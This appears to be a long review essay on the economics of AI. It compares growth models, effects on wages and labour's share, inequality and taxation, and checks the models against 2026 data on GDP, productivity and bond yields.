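Bayesian Investor's forecast of at least 30 percent growth by 2040 depends on capable robots arriving around 2030. He argues that the data behind the simulations end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effects of AI systems that can learn many different tasks. The research group METR has measured AI completing longer and longer tasks, and he expects the same trend in physical work. He thinks robots' software can already learn about as well as people can and mostly needs more data and computing power, and that the remaining work is fairly ordinary hardware engineering.

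In the model, with σ = 0.3, effective labour grows 30 percent a year only if machines take over about 21 percent of the remaining human tasks every year. The estimated rate in private business since 1950 is 1.7 percent a year, and the fast simulation starts at 4 percent.

A robot that could learn almost any job might make such a rate possible, because engineers would no longer have to design a new machine for each task. He is also right about the data, since a long historical average reacts slowly to a sudden change. But his argument is weakest when it moves from cognitive to physical tasks. An improved AI system can be copied to every computer within days, while a better robot has to be manufactured. Jones notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 driverless race run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

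### Letting investors set the pace

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), a model in which people choose how much to invest in AI. The money pays for more chips, better chips and better algorithms, which together increase the supply of AI workers and let them do more kinds of tasks.

In the default simulation, the best investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that. If full automation were worth the whole $50 trillion a year, bringing it forward by six months would justify spending $25 trillion. By comparison, OpenAI and its partners planned to invest $500 billion in their Stargate data centres.

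Growth in GATE accelerates long before full automation. It can pass 20 percent a year when AI can do 30 percent of economically useful tasks, and 30 percent a year when it can do about 50 to 70 percent. In the default simulation, the world economy grows 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely.

They therefore added three obstacles. AI developers capture only part of the value they create, so they invest less. Investors see a 50 percent chance that AI will never automate more than 30 percent of tasks. Workers who lose their tasks never move to others. With all three obstacles, growth still reaches 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

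The first two obstacles reduce the initial investment only from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, which is still many times what investors spent. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the difference. Investors may fear future regulation or taxes, or may doubt that AI will soon do physical work. Potlogea and Ho also suspect that investors are too cautious. But factories could not have produced $25 trillion worth of AI equipment in 2025 at any price, so at least part of the difference comes from the model's treatment of supply.

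GATE's rapid growth also depends on σ, which is about 0.61 in the default version. If AI became infinitely productive in tasks that account for 30 percent of costs, and the displaced workers moved to other tasks, the weak-link formula would limit output to 2.5 times its old level. With σ at 0.3, the limit would be 1.7 times. At 20 percent growth a year, output would reach the first limit in five years and the second in less than three. Further growth would require more automation or more investment. Potlogea and Ho report that growth usually still accelerates when they make σ much lower.

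Some critics think the model is too aggressive because it leaves out the slow spread of technology, the difficulty of building robots and the market power of large companies. Others think it is too conservative because it has no general growth in TFP and doesn't allow AI software to improve itself rapidly without a matching boom in the whole economy. Potlogea and Ho conclude that explosive growth is plausible but far from certain. That is a fair reading of the model, but its investment forecast failed, which is a strong reason to ignore its dates.

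| | Korinek and colleagues | Jones and Tonetti | GATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the pace | Assumed spread of AI and gain per use | How fast machines improve | How much people invest |
| σ between tasks | 0.5 | 0.3 in the March draft | 0.61 |
| Physical work | Stays with people | Automated gradually | Automated, without modelling robots |
| Fastest growth shown | 15 percent by 2030 | 13 percent in 2040, rising further | 23 percent in 2027, rising further |

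### What could slow adoption

In the scenarios for 2030, AI spreads much faster than electricity and computers did. Jones estimates that each of those took about 50 years to change the economy. If the scenarios' adoption curves continued beyond 2030, AI use would rise from 10 to 90 percent of suitable work in about 19 years in the modest scenario, 9 years in the substantial one and 6 years in the extreme one.

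If that rise took 50 years instead, people would use AI for only 13 percent of suitable work at the start of 2030. The TFP gain in the substantial scenario would then be about 1 percent rather than 3. The OECD also treats adoption as a central uncertainty. According to Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026), the OECD estimates AI's productivity gains in seven rich countries separately for slow, medium and fast adoption.

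AI should spread faster than electricity did, because most offices already have the computers and internet connections it needs. Korinek and colleagues note that people have adopted the latest language models even faster than their scenarios assume. But starting to use a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a company around one. A bank that lets AI prepare loan decisions, for example, has to settle who checks them and who is responsible for mistakes, and cheaper AI does little to speed that up.

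Physical work will probably take longer, because a machine can be better than people on average and still lose permission to work if it handles a few unusual situations badly. Self-driving cars are an example. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports that Waymo gives more than half a million driverless rides a week. By the company's own analysis, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Yet in November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several drove into a closed construction zone. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

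A shortage of electricity could also hold back AI, because new power stations and grid connections often take longer to build than the data centres they supply. In Korinek and colleagues' model, such delays would make capital harder to expand, which could lower the extreme scenario's GDP gain by 2030 from 32 to 21 percent.

Public resistance is harder to model, and Korinek and colleagues leave politics out of their model. Their extreme scenario would give millions of office workers a strong reason to demand limits on AI within a few years. The harms may also arrive before most of the benefits. Jones points out that using AI to damage a single weak link, such as the financial system, can do great harm at once. A serious attack could lead governments to restrict AI while its contribution to growth was still small.

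## Work out who receives the gains

Most people live mainly on wages, so faster growth raises their living standards only if wages rise too or they receive income from somewhere else. The average wage depends on two things:

average wage = output per worker × labour share

Wages can therefore rise while labour's share falls. If output per worker rises 50 percent and labour's share drops from 60 to 45 percent, the average wage rises 12.5 percent. With that drop in labour's share, output per worker has to rise by a third to keep the average wage level. If the share fell from 60 to 6 percent, output per worker would have to rise tenfold.

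American wages have grown for decades while labour's share of output declined. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that the decline even helped wages grow. When technology moves work from people to machines, workers get a smaller share of a larger output. Whether their wages rise depends on how much capital there is per worker, because letting machines do more adds a lot to output when machines are plentiful.

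For the United States, they estimate that a 1 percent fall in labour's share (from 60 to 59.4 percent, for example) raises the average wage by about 2.4 percent. By this estimate, the falling share accounted for about 16 percent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. They also estimate that the slight rise in labour's share after 1995 held wages back in eleven other rich countries.

These estimates assume competitive markets. Autor and Kausik acknowledge that wages would fall along with labour's share if the share fell because large firms gained the power to charge more or pay less. The size of the effect also depends on the units used to measure capital. In the simplest version of their formula, where the elasticity of substitution (σ) between capital and labour is 1, measuring capital per hour of work in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would reverse the result. The 16 percent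 is therefore weak evidence, but a falling labour share still need not mean falling wages.

### When cheaper machines raise wages

*Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2019) shows that new technology raises the average wage if investment goods, such as machines and computers, become cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they have. It also finds that new technology is unlikely to lower wages for all workers at once.

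In the long run, investment brings the return on capital back to its usual level, so the gains go to workers. For small changes,

labour share × rise in wages + capital share × rise in the rental price of capital = rise in TFP

In the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI raises TFP by about 3.2 percent by 2030. If the rental price of capital stays the same, wages rise by 3.2 / 0.6, or a little over 5 percent. If capital is slow to arrive, its owners can charge more for it and can take the whole gain. The table shows the average wage in 2030, compared with a path without AI.

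| Rise in capital for each 1 percent rise in its rental price | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | −1.6 percent | −9.2 percent |
| 3 percent (their choice) | +2.1 percent | +9.7 percent |
| 6 percent | +3.7 percent | +18.3 percent |
| Unlimited | +5.6 percent | +30.1 percent |

The last row is Caselli and Manning's case. It describes the long run, when investors have had time to build everything profitable. The first two rows are more realistic over a few years.

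Wages are most at risk when AI takes over many tasks but saves little on each, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call so-so automation. Workers then lose all the pay for those tasks, while the economy gains little. In an example with scarce capital from Korinek and colleagues, GDP rises 7.2 percent while total labour income falls. Keeping cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level would then take 84 percent of the GDP gain.

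### How wages could fall permanently

Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as residents, wages return to their old level once investors have built enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, residents as a group gain by specialising, although those who compete most directly with the newcomers may lose. Similarly, adding more machines that are good but imperfect substitutes for people makes human work more valuable.

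This reassuring result can fail if robots draw capital away from workers. Suppose investors can buy either tools for workers or robots that need no workers. When robots become more productive, investors buy fewer tools, until the tools that remain earn as much as robots do. Each worker then has fewer tools and produces less. If tools earn a third of the income in the businesses that employ people, doubling the productivity of robots lowers wages by 29 percent. Wages can rise only if workers' own productivity grows more than half as fast as that of robots.

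Caselli and Manning's result doesn't apply here because the return on capital never falls back to its usual level. Investors can always earn more from robots than they would by equipping workers at the old return.

Wages could also fall because robots, and the factories and power stations they need, use land and natural resources that would otherwise make people more productive. The table shows the long-run direction of wages if technology improves machines but not people.

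| | No shortage of land | Land earns 5 percent of income |
|---|---|---|
| Machines are close but imperfect substitutes for people (σ above 1) | Wages rise quickly | Wages rise if σ is below 20 |
| Machines are perfect substitutes | Wages stagnate | Wages fall towards zero |

With a land share of 20 percent, wages would rise only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, were below 5. The evidence puts σ at 1 or less today, so machines would have to become almost exact replacements for people before land could push wages down. That could happen under full automation. Wages could also grow if technology made people more productive, but inventors would have little reason to work on that once machines could do the same jobs.

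### A race between automation and investment

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines take over increasingly complex ones. In their model, wages depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation.

A small version of the task model shows why. In it, σ between tasks is 0.5, and one machine does as much as one worker in any task it can do. The wage is 1 when people do every task themselves.

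| Tasks machines can do | Wage with 10 machines per worker | Labour share with 10 machines per worker | Wage with 100 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100 percent | 1 |
| 50 percent | 3.3 | 91 percent | 3.9 |
| 75 percent | 4.4 | 53 percent | 13.5 |
| 90 percent | 1.2 | 11 percent | 30.5 |
| All | 1 | 9 percent | 1 |

Wages rise at first because people concentrate on the tasks machines can't do, while machines do the others. With ten machines per worker, the wage peaks at about 4.7 when machines can do 70 percent of tasks. It then falls because too many people compete for the remaining tasks. With a hundred machines per worker, the wage is still rising at 90 percent automation, because machines produce so much that the human tasks limit total output. Once machines can do everything, an additional worker is worth no more than an additional machine, and the wage drops back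 to 1.

Korinek and Suh similarly conclude that wages may rise forever if there are always more complex tasks for people to do and automation is slow enough. If human abilities have an upper limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can start falling before then if automation far outpaces investment. Automating research could raise the returns to labour as well as capital. A shortage of natural resources would make the fall in wages worse.

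Trammell and Korinek agree that wages would probably rise at first, but they are less sure about the collapse. Today's data come from an economy in which people and machines mostly do different things. We can't tell from these data how much a person would produce relative to a machine if both did the same work, so the historical record is compatible with either low or high wages after full automation.

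Automation could lower wages for a long time, even if they eventually recover. Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018), in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, model an economy in which only capital owners and skilled workers save. Automation raises both growth and inequality in nearly every version of the model. In the main version, real wages fall before they recover, and in an earlier draft they warned that the recovery "can easily take generations." It may therefore come too late for people who are working now.

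### Earning what a computer would cost

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) describes an economy in which AI can do all useful work and computing power keeps growing. Some work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Restrepo calls this bottleneck work and finds that machines eventually do every kind of it, sometimes alongside people. People may keep some supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, which the economy can grow without.

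In either case, the cost of the computing that would replace a worker limits what the worker can earn:

highest wage = price of computing × computing needed to do the same work

If it costs $15 an hour to replace a translator, no employer will pay a translator more than that. The wage doesn't fall to zero, because every hour that a person works frees computing for another use. People in supplementary work earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise firms would automate their jobs.

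More efficient AI doesn't necessarily lower this limit. If AI needed half as much computing for every kind of work, each unit of computing would produce twice as much and be worth twice as much, so the limit would stay the same. But if AI improved only at translation, translators would earn less.

In the model, labour's share can't exceed the share of all computing that human brains provide. It eventually goes to zero, because computing can grow without limit and the number of people can't. By Trammell and Korinek's estimate, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 match about 10 million of the world's 8 billion brains. If their computing power kept growing at its recent rate, it would match all 8 billion in about eight years. Labour's share could then be at most about half, and after another eight years at most about 0.1 percent. The calculation assumes that AI can do all work as efficiently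 as a brain, which it can't yet.

Restrepo nevertheless concludes that total wages would be higher than before such AI existed. In the proof, a representative group of workers moves to a zone without AI and makes goods the old way. They could still produce as much as they used to earn, so in an efficient economy their work outside the zone can't be worth less than that.

The proof holds if people's skills and computing are the only scarce resources. In practice, workers in the zone would also need land, energy and equipment, and they would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo accepts this exception, but expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy too. The result also applies only to workers as a group. A surgeon who earns a high income because few people can operate would lose that advantage once machines could operate too.

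The speed of these losses depends on what limits automation. If computing is scarce, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If computing is plentiful and each advance requires a better algorithm, a breakthrough can cut a whole profession's pay almost at once.

### How the average wage can rise while most people gain nothing

The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues shows how misleading an average wage can be. In 2030, the average wage is 9.7 percent higher than it would have been without AI, but cognitive wages are 11.5 percent lower and 17.9 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. Wages in all other occupations are 33.6 percent higher, because the model leaves out robots, so physical work becomes relatively scarce. Labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent.

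To see where the 9.7 percent comes from, imagine an economy that would have had 100 people in work without AI, each earning 1.

| Occupations | People in work without AI | People in work with AI | Wage with AI | Total pay with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 62 | 49 | 0.89 | 43 |
| All other | 38 | 43 | 1.34 | 57 |
| All | 100 | 92 | 1.10 | 100 |

In the full model, total pay is only 0.5 percent higher than without AI, and about 8 percent fewer people share it. The average wage still rises because it counts only people with jobs. Nearly all of the 32 percent gain in GDP goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher.

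Edhan and Hellman find that when the economy is close to full automation, total labour income can shrink because fewer jobs are left, even as average pay in those jobs holds steady or rises.

How quickly wages adjust has an even stranger effect on the average. In the extreme scenario, employers can respond to lower demand for office work by cutting pay or jobs.

| How fast cognitive wages adjust | Cognitive wages | Other wages | Average wage | Cognitive unemployment |
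|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | −42.2 percent | +70.1 percent | +1.6 percent | 2.6 percent |
| Half the gap in one year (their choice) | −11.5 percent | +33.6 percent | +9.7 percent | 17.9 percent |
| Half the gap in about seven years | +2.8 percent | +21.1 percent | +11.9 percent | 24.0 percent |

The average wage among people who still have jobs rises most when the most people lose theirs. Total labour income and the number of people who earn it are therefore better measures of how workers are doing.

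The losses in this scenario are large, but the economy could afford to compensate for them. A transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together, would keep cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level. Everyone else would still be more than 20 percent better off on average. Governments have never made transfers of that size in response to new technology. After Chinese imports displaced many American factory workers, most of those who lost out received little compensation.

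Electricians, carers and other workers outside offices might not keep their gains, which depend on physical work remaining difficult to automate. Good robots would expose them to the same competition as office workers. In the model, displaced office workers also earn the full wage of a new occupation immediately, which overstates how well people do when they change careers.

Pay could also change within an occupation. Korinek and colleagues cite work by Autor and Thompson on jobs that combine simple and expert tasks. If AI takes over the simple tasks, the remaining job requires more expertise and pays better. If it takes over the expert tasks, more people can do the job and its pay falls. In studies listed by Trammell and Korinek, AI narrowed productivity gaps between workers in coding, customer service and writing, but widened them in debating and among entrepreneurs in developing countries.

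### Work that people want people to do

Restrepo's limit on wages assumes that customers will accept a machine's work if it is good enough. That is plausible when they mostly care about the result. Few parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch," to use Restrepo's example. Therapy is a harder case, but many patients might accept a system that was always available and never tired.

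Some services, such as live music or childcare, are different because the customer is paying for a person. Computers have played chess better than the world champion since the late 1990s, yet people still watch human players. If customers won't accept a machine version at any price, the cost of computing doesn't limit the worker's wage.

How much people could earn then depends on the share of income that customers spend on human work. If output grew tenfold and people spent 10 percent of it on services that only humans can provide, total wages would equal today's entire output, or about 1.7 times today's wages. If they spent only 1 percent, total wages would fall to about a sixth of today's. We can learn little from current spending about which is more likely, because most people have never had to decide how much extra they would pay to have a human do the work.

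Trammell and Korinek compare human workers to horses and sailing boats. Motor vehicles and motorboats took over most of their work, and spending on horses and sailing boats became a tiny share of the economy. Yet the total amount spent on them, adjusted for inflation, has fluctuated without approaching zero. People now buy them mainly for sport and pleasure. Economic theory doesn't determine whether spending on an old-fashioned service will rise or fall once a newer substitute exists.

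The comparison is less comforting because the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1920 to only about 3 million by 1960, which left far fewer animals to share the spending. The number of people wouldn't shrink to match demand. If total spending on human services stayed level while the rest of the economy grew, wages would stay level too, and people would need another source of income to benefit from growth.

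A few performers might also earn much of the money. Millions of people can watch the same chess champion or singer, but a nursery teacher can look after only a few children. Care work would therefore support many more jobs than entertainment, if parents and patients still preferred people to machines.

### Who owns the machines

If most income goes to capital, living standards depend on who owns the capital. In the United States, the richest tenth of households hold about two thirds of household wealth, and the poorer half hold less than 3 percent, according to the Federal Reserve. If capital income were divided the same way, about two thirds of the extra GDP in the extreme scenario would go to the richest tenth.

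In 2013 the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because rich people save more and earn higher returns, until a war or another shock reverses the process. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) argues that Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about a fully automated future. In the past, hammers lost value when there were too few workers to use them. As rich people accumulated capital, each unit of it earned less and workers became more valuable. Machines that work by themselves would remove this limit.

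Small differences in saving could then greatly widen gaps in wealth. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and earn 10 percent a year on it, but one reinvests half of its earnings and the other a fifth. The first family is more than four times as rich after 50 years and 18 times as rich after a century. Today, the second family's children might catch up by earning high salaries, but this would be almost impossible if wages were a tiny part of income. Forethought's *will automation cause runaway inequality*, an interview with Trammell, therefore covers the growing importance of inheritance. It also covers how wealth is already becoming more concentrated as returns move into private investments, which small savers often can't buy.

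The economist Brian Albrecht's reply, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), singles out two claims, that labour's share of income will go to zero and that a global progressive tax on capital is then almost the only way to prevent extreme inequality. These claims depend on several separate questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ultimately bears a tax.

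Labour's share goes to zero only if machines are good substitutes for people in almost everything, including services where customers now prefer a human. Machines also lose value, and owners have to replace them before they can get richer. If $100 of computers earns $40 a year but loses $30 in value, the owner gains only $10. AI chips become outdated quickly, so capital's share of GDP could overstate what their owners have left to spend or reinvest.

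Everyone could also have high living standards despite extreme inequality. If output became ten times as large, a tax of 6 percent of output would raise as much as all of today's wages. Trammell and Patel's concern would remain, since a few families could still own nearly everything and have great political power. But preventing poverty would require a much smaller tax than preventing wealth from becoming concentrated.

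### What governments could tax instead of wages

Rich countries raise much of their revenue from taxes on wages, so if labour's share of GDP fell, their revenue would fall relative to GDP too. A 30 percent tax on wages brings in 18 percent of GDP when labour's share is 60 percent, but 13.5 percent when it is 45 percent. More people would need help at the same time.

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025), Korinek and the economist Lee Lockwood propose changing the tax system in two stages. As AI replaces workers, governments would first rely more on taxes on consumption, which people pay whether they live on wages or on capital. Later, AI systems might use a growing share of output to expand themselves. Human consumption would then be too small a part of the economy to provide enough revenue, so governments would have to tax the AI systems directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing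 these systems to harvesting a resource that grows. Taking more today leaves less to grow, so the best tax rate depends on how much people value the present over the future.

Economists often object that taxing capital discourages investment and so lowers wages. Full automation would weaken this objection. If machines were perfect substitutes for people, additional machines would no longer raise wages, so workers would lose little if a tax reduced investment. But lower investment would still slow growth, leaving governments less to collect and distribute later.

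Investors could also move their machines to countries with lower taxes, so Trammell and Patel propose a global tax. Agreement would be hard to reach, since any country that stayed out could attract data centres and factories. Land and minerals can't move, so one country can tax them on its own. If natural resources become the main limit on production, much of the income will go to their owners. Trammell and Patel also discuss taxes on natural resources and inheritances.

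Governments could instead give people a share of the capital. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns. Autor and Kausik point to Norway, which invests its oil profits in a public fund that benefits most of its citizens. However, a new public fund would have to buy shares in AI companies at market prices. If investors already expect those companies to do well, the shares will be expensive, and the fund will gain only if AI turns out more profitable than the market expects. Governments can avoid paying those prices by taking shares as a form of tax, although investors would then bear the cost.

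### Countries that own little AI capital

Many poorer countries have caught up with richer ones by combining cheap labour with foreign equipment and methods. Forethought says this could end. If a robot cost the same everywhere, a company would have little reason to build its factory where wages were low. It would instead choose places with cheap energy, good transport and reliable courts. India and the Philippines might be affected earlier, because they export a lot of office work that AI could do without robots.

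GDP could also become a poor guide to living standards in these countries. Suppose foreign companies build automated factories that raise a country's GDP by half but employ nobody there. The profits belong to people abroad, so residents gain only from taxes, payments for land and energy, and any goods that become cheaper. A government competing for such factories might offer low taxes and give up much of that gain.

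Cheaper goods and services could still be very valuable. A rural clinic with few doctors might benefit more from medical AI than a large hospital, even if a foreign company owns the system. Trade would also raise the income of countries that export copper or other materials used to build machines. The benefits would depend on the prices AI companies charged, and a few dominant suppliers could keep prices far above their costs.

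Mineral wealth shows what can go wrong when income doesn't depend on most people's work. Autor and Kausik note that monarchs or a few oligarchs often control mineral-rich economies, which tend to have low labour shares, large wealth gaps and poor records on democratic freedom. Norway avoided this, but it was already a democracy when it found oil. Its oil fund also shows that a country can own shares in foreign companies without hosting their factories or data centres. Countries with few savings can't easily do the same, and they have the least time to build a fund if AI advances quickly.

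## Check the answer against data, markets and forecasts

The economic figures available in late 2026 rule out only the most extreme near-term forecasts about AI and growth. American growth is healthy but ordinary. Bond yields react when companies release new AI models, though economists disagree about what the reaction means. Most forecasters expect growth to stay near its recent average.

### A strong quarter in an ordinary year

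US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026 (The Rio Times, *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%*, 2026). An annual rate is how much the economy would grow if the pace lasted a full year, and the actual growth in those three months was 1.1 percent. The annual rate was 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025 (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026), then 2.5 and 2.2 percent in the next two quarters (Financial Express, *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate*, 2026). Over the four quarters together, the economy grew about 2.3 percent.

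Productivity, here meaning output per hour of work in nonfarm businesses, has also been ordinary. The table uses figures the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in November 2026.

| Period | Growth of output per hour (percent a year) |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2 |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5 |
| Late 2019 to late 2026 | 2.2 |
| 2023 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 3.2 |
| 2025 | 2.3 |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 |

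Productivity growth has recovered from the weak 2010s, but only to its long-run average. AI can't explain the whole recovery, because the current period began three years before ChatGPT came out. The Bureau calculated its latest figures before the government raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP, so the Bureau's next release, due on December 8, may show slightly faster productivity growth.

Hours worked rose only 0.2 percent over the past year. Employers added 584,000 jobs in 2025, down from 2.0 million in 2024, according to The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* (2026). Economists quoted there mostly blame trade and immigration policy, though some businesses are also unsure how many people they will need as they invest in AI.

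There is no sign of mass layoffs. In September 2026, employers hired 5.4 million people and laid off 1.6 million, little changed from August, as The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports. New claims for unemployment benefits were at a 57-year low in November. But companies can also replace people by hiring fewer of them, which would affect young workers first.

Karger and colleagues review the evidence on AI and young workers' employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it wasn't linked to whether a firm had adopted AI, so the cause of the decline in both countries is still uncertain.

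### Building data centres and using AI

AI adds to GDP when companies build data centres and again when people use AI to produce more. Only the second is evidence that AI makes the economy more productive.

Construction and equipment currently have the more visible effect. *US-Konjunktur bleibt in Schwung* (Putzier, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that American investment in AI will reach 1.9 percent of GDP. Investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter, according to the first estimate (Boston 25 News, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026).

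Much of this money buys imported chips, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. If a company spends $100 million on servers, $70 million of it on imports, investment rises by $100 million but GDP rises by only $30 million. Suppose AI investment went from 1.3 to 1.9 percent of GDP in a year, with 60 percent of the increase spent on imports. That would add about 0.24 percentage points to growth. If investment then stayed at 1.9 percent of GDP, it would add almost nothing to growth the following year, because it would grow only as fast as the economy.

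The gains from using AI should eventually appear in TFP. Korinek and colleagues estimate a gain of 0.3 percent so far, or 0.1 percentage points a year if it took three years. That is smaller than an ordinary revision to the data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recently raised its estimates of productivity growth in both 2024 and 2025 by 0.2 points.

### Why small effects fit both paths

If AI has only a small effect on growth today, that effect could stay small or later become very large. The table compares two hypothetical paths for what AI adds to annual growth.

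| Year | Constant effect (percentage points) | Effect that doubles every year (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 3.2 |

Productivity growth often changes by a percentage point from one year to the next for other reasons, so nobody could reliably tell these paths apart before about the fourth year.

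Muted data should therefore change people's minds only slightly. Suppose someone considers both paths equally likely, and thinks ordinary growth in 2026 has a 95 percent chance on the first path and an 85 percent chance on the second. After seeing ordinary growth, they should raise their probability for the first path from 50 to 53 percent.

The data count more heavily against models that predicted large effects by now, such as GATE. Its investment forecast for 2025 has already proved wrong, and its growth forecast for 2027 would require an almost instant change. The data don't yet rule out Korinek and colleagues' scenarios because these diverge mostly after 2027. If productivity is still growing about 2 percent a year in 2029, their two faster scenarios will be hard to defend.

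### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching acceleration

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) defined a singularity as growth above 20 percent a year and looked for signs that should appear before growth takes off.

The tests come from a model with two inputs, labour and "information capital" (computers, software and similar assets). If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between them is above 1, rapidly improving information capital earns a growing share of income. Growth then accelerates because it depends increasingly on the input that improves fastest. In one simulation, the number of workers is constant, capital improves 10 percent a year and σ is 1.25. Growth passes 20 percent a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80 percent, and becomes extremely fast after about 70 years.

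The second column gives results from an earlier draft, whose data end between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign of an acceleration | Nordhaus's result | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour is above 1 | Unclear, since estimates are close to 1 | Most evidence still puts it at or below 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | No | Up from the 2010s, but only to its long-run average |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes | Yes, since labour's share is the lowest on record |
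| Capital is growing ever faster than output | No | Too early to tell, though investment is growing fast |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes, but slowly | Probably, given the spending on data centres |

Nordhaus also checked whether official statistics were missing rapid gains from information technology. Such gains should have raised productivity in the industries that use computers, but he found that they had not.

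Capital's share of income gives the clearest date. In the draft, it was rising by 0.47 percentage points a year and would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years. Non-labour income is now 47.0 percent of nonfarm business output. At the same rate, it would reach 80 percent around 2096, so another decade of data has hardly changed the date.

This agreement offers limited reassurance, because extending a trend can't reveal a sudden break in it. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, labour's share falls 15 percentage points by 2030, about nine times as fast as in Nordhaus's projection. Labour's share can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and Nordhaus acknowledged that nobody fully understood the rise in capital's share.

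The first test may also be the wrong one. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth can accelerate even when σ between tasks is low, as long as machines keep taking over more tasks. Estimating σ between capital and labour from past data would give little warning of such an acceleration. Nordhaus's tests are therefore useful for detecting a gradual acceleration driven by cheaper computers, but they could miss one that begins when AI learns to do most jobs.

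### What interest rates should do

Bond prices depend on what investors expect over decades, so they might reveal a coming acceleration before it appears in GDP. The argument comes from the standard model of saving, which is also the source of the earlier formula for growth under full automation:

real interest rate = ρ + η · expected growth of consumption

The real interest rate is the rate after inflation, and ρ and η again stand for impatience and the preference for steady consumption. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest. If ρ is 1 percent and η is 2, the real interest rate is 5 percent when people expect 2 percent growth and 21 percent when they expect 10 percent. The model tends to predict higher rates than safe bonds pay, so changes in rates are more informative than their level.

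Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out that fear of extinction should also raise rates, because people who doubt they will be alive have little reason to save. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) summarises the argument that saving matters less if the future holds either complete abundance or no people. According to Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Chow and co-authors found that countries with higher expected and actual growth tend to have higher medium-term real rates. Earlier studies, many of which used short-term rates, had found a weak or even negative relationship.

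A long-term bond is surprisingly insensitive to a modest chance of explosive growth. Consider a bond that pays $1, after inflation, in 30 years. With the values above and continuous compounding, it is worth 22.3 cents if growth will certainly be 2 percent and 0.2 cents if growth will certainly be 10 percent. If investors think there is a 10 percent chance of the faster path, the bond is worth

0.9 × 22.3 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 20.1 cents

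That price corresponds to an interest rate of 5.35 percent, only 0.35 points higher than without AI. Average expected growth has risen from 2 to 2.8 percent, and putting this average into the formula would have given 6.6 percent. The actual rate is lower because investors value the bond mostly for the futures in which they will be relatively poor. Normal-looking interest rates are thus evidence against a widespread belief that explosive growth is likely, but they can't rule out that investors give it a 10 percent chance.

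### Bond yields around model releases

Andrews and Farboodi studied how investors respond to news of progress in AI by looking at the yields on US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. A yield is the annual return a buyer gets by holding the bond until it matures. Government bonds are useful here because their payments, unlike share prices, don't depend on the profits of AI companies.

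Long-term yields fell. The average decline exceeded 0.1 percentage points for some maturities and lasted about six weeks after the release. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

Yields fell mainly around releases that counted as good news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi classified a release as good news if forecasters on the website Metaculus then expected general AI sooner than before, and as bad news if they expected it later. Yields did not rise after the bad news, possibly because even those releases made forecasters somewhat more optimistic about AI, as other Metaculus questions suggest.

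The simple theory predicts the opposite if good news about AI means faster growth. With η at 2, the average release would have lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 points a year or the annual probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 points.

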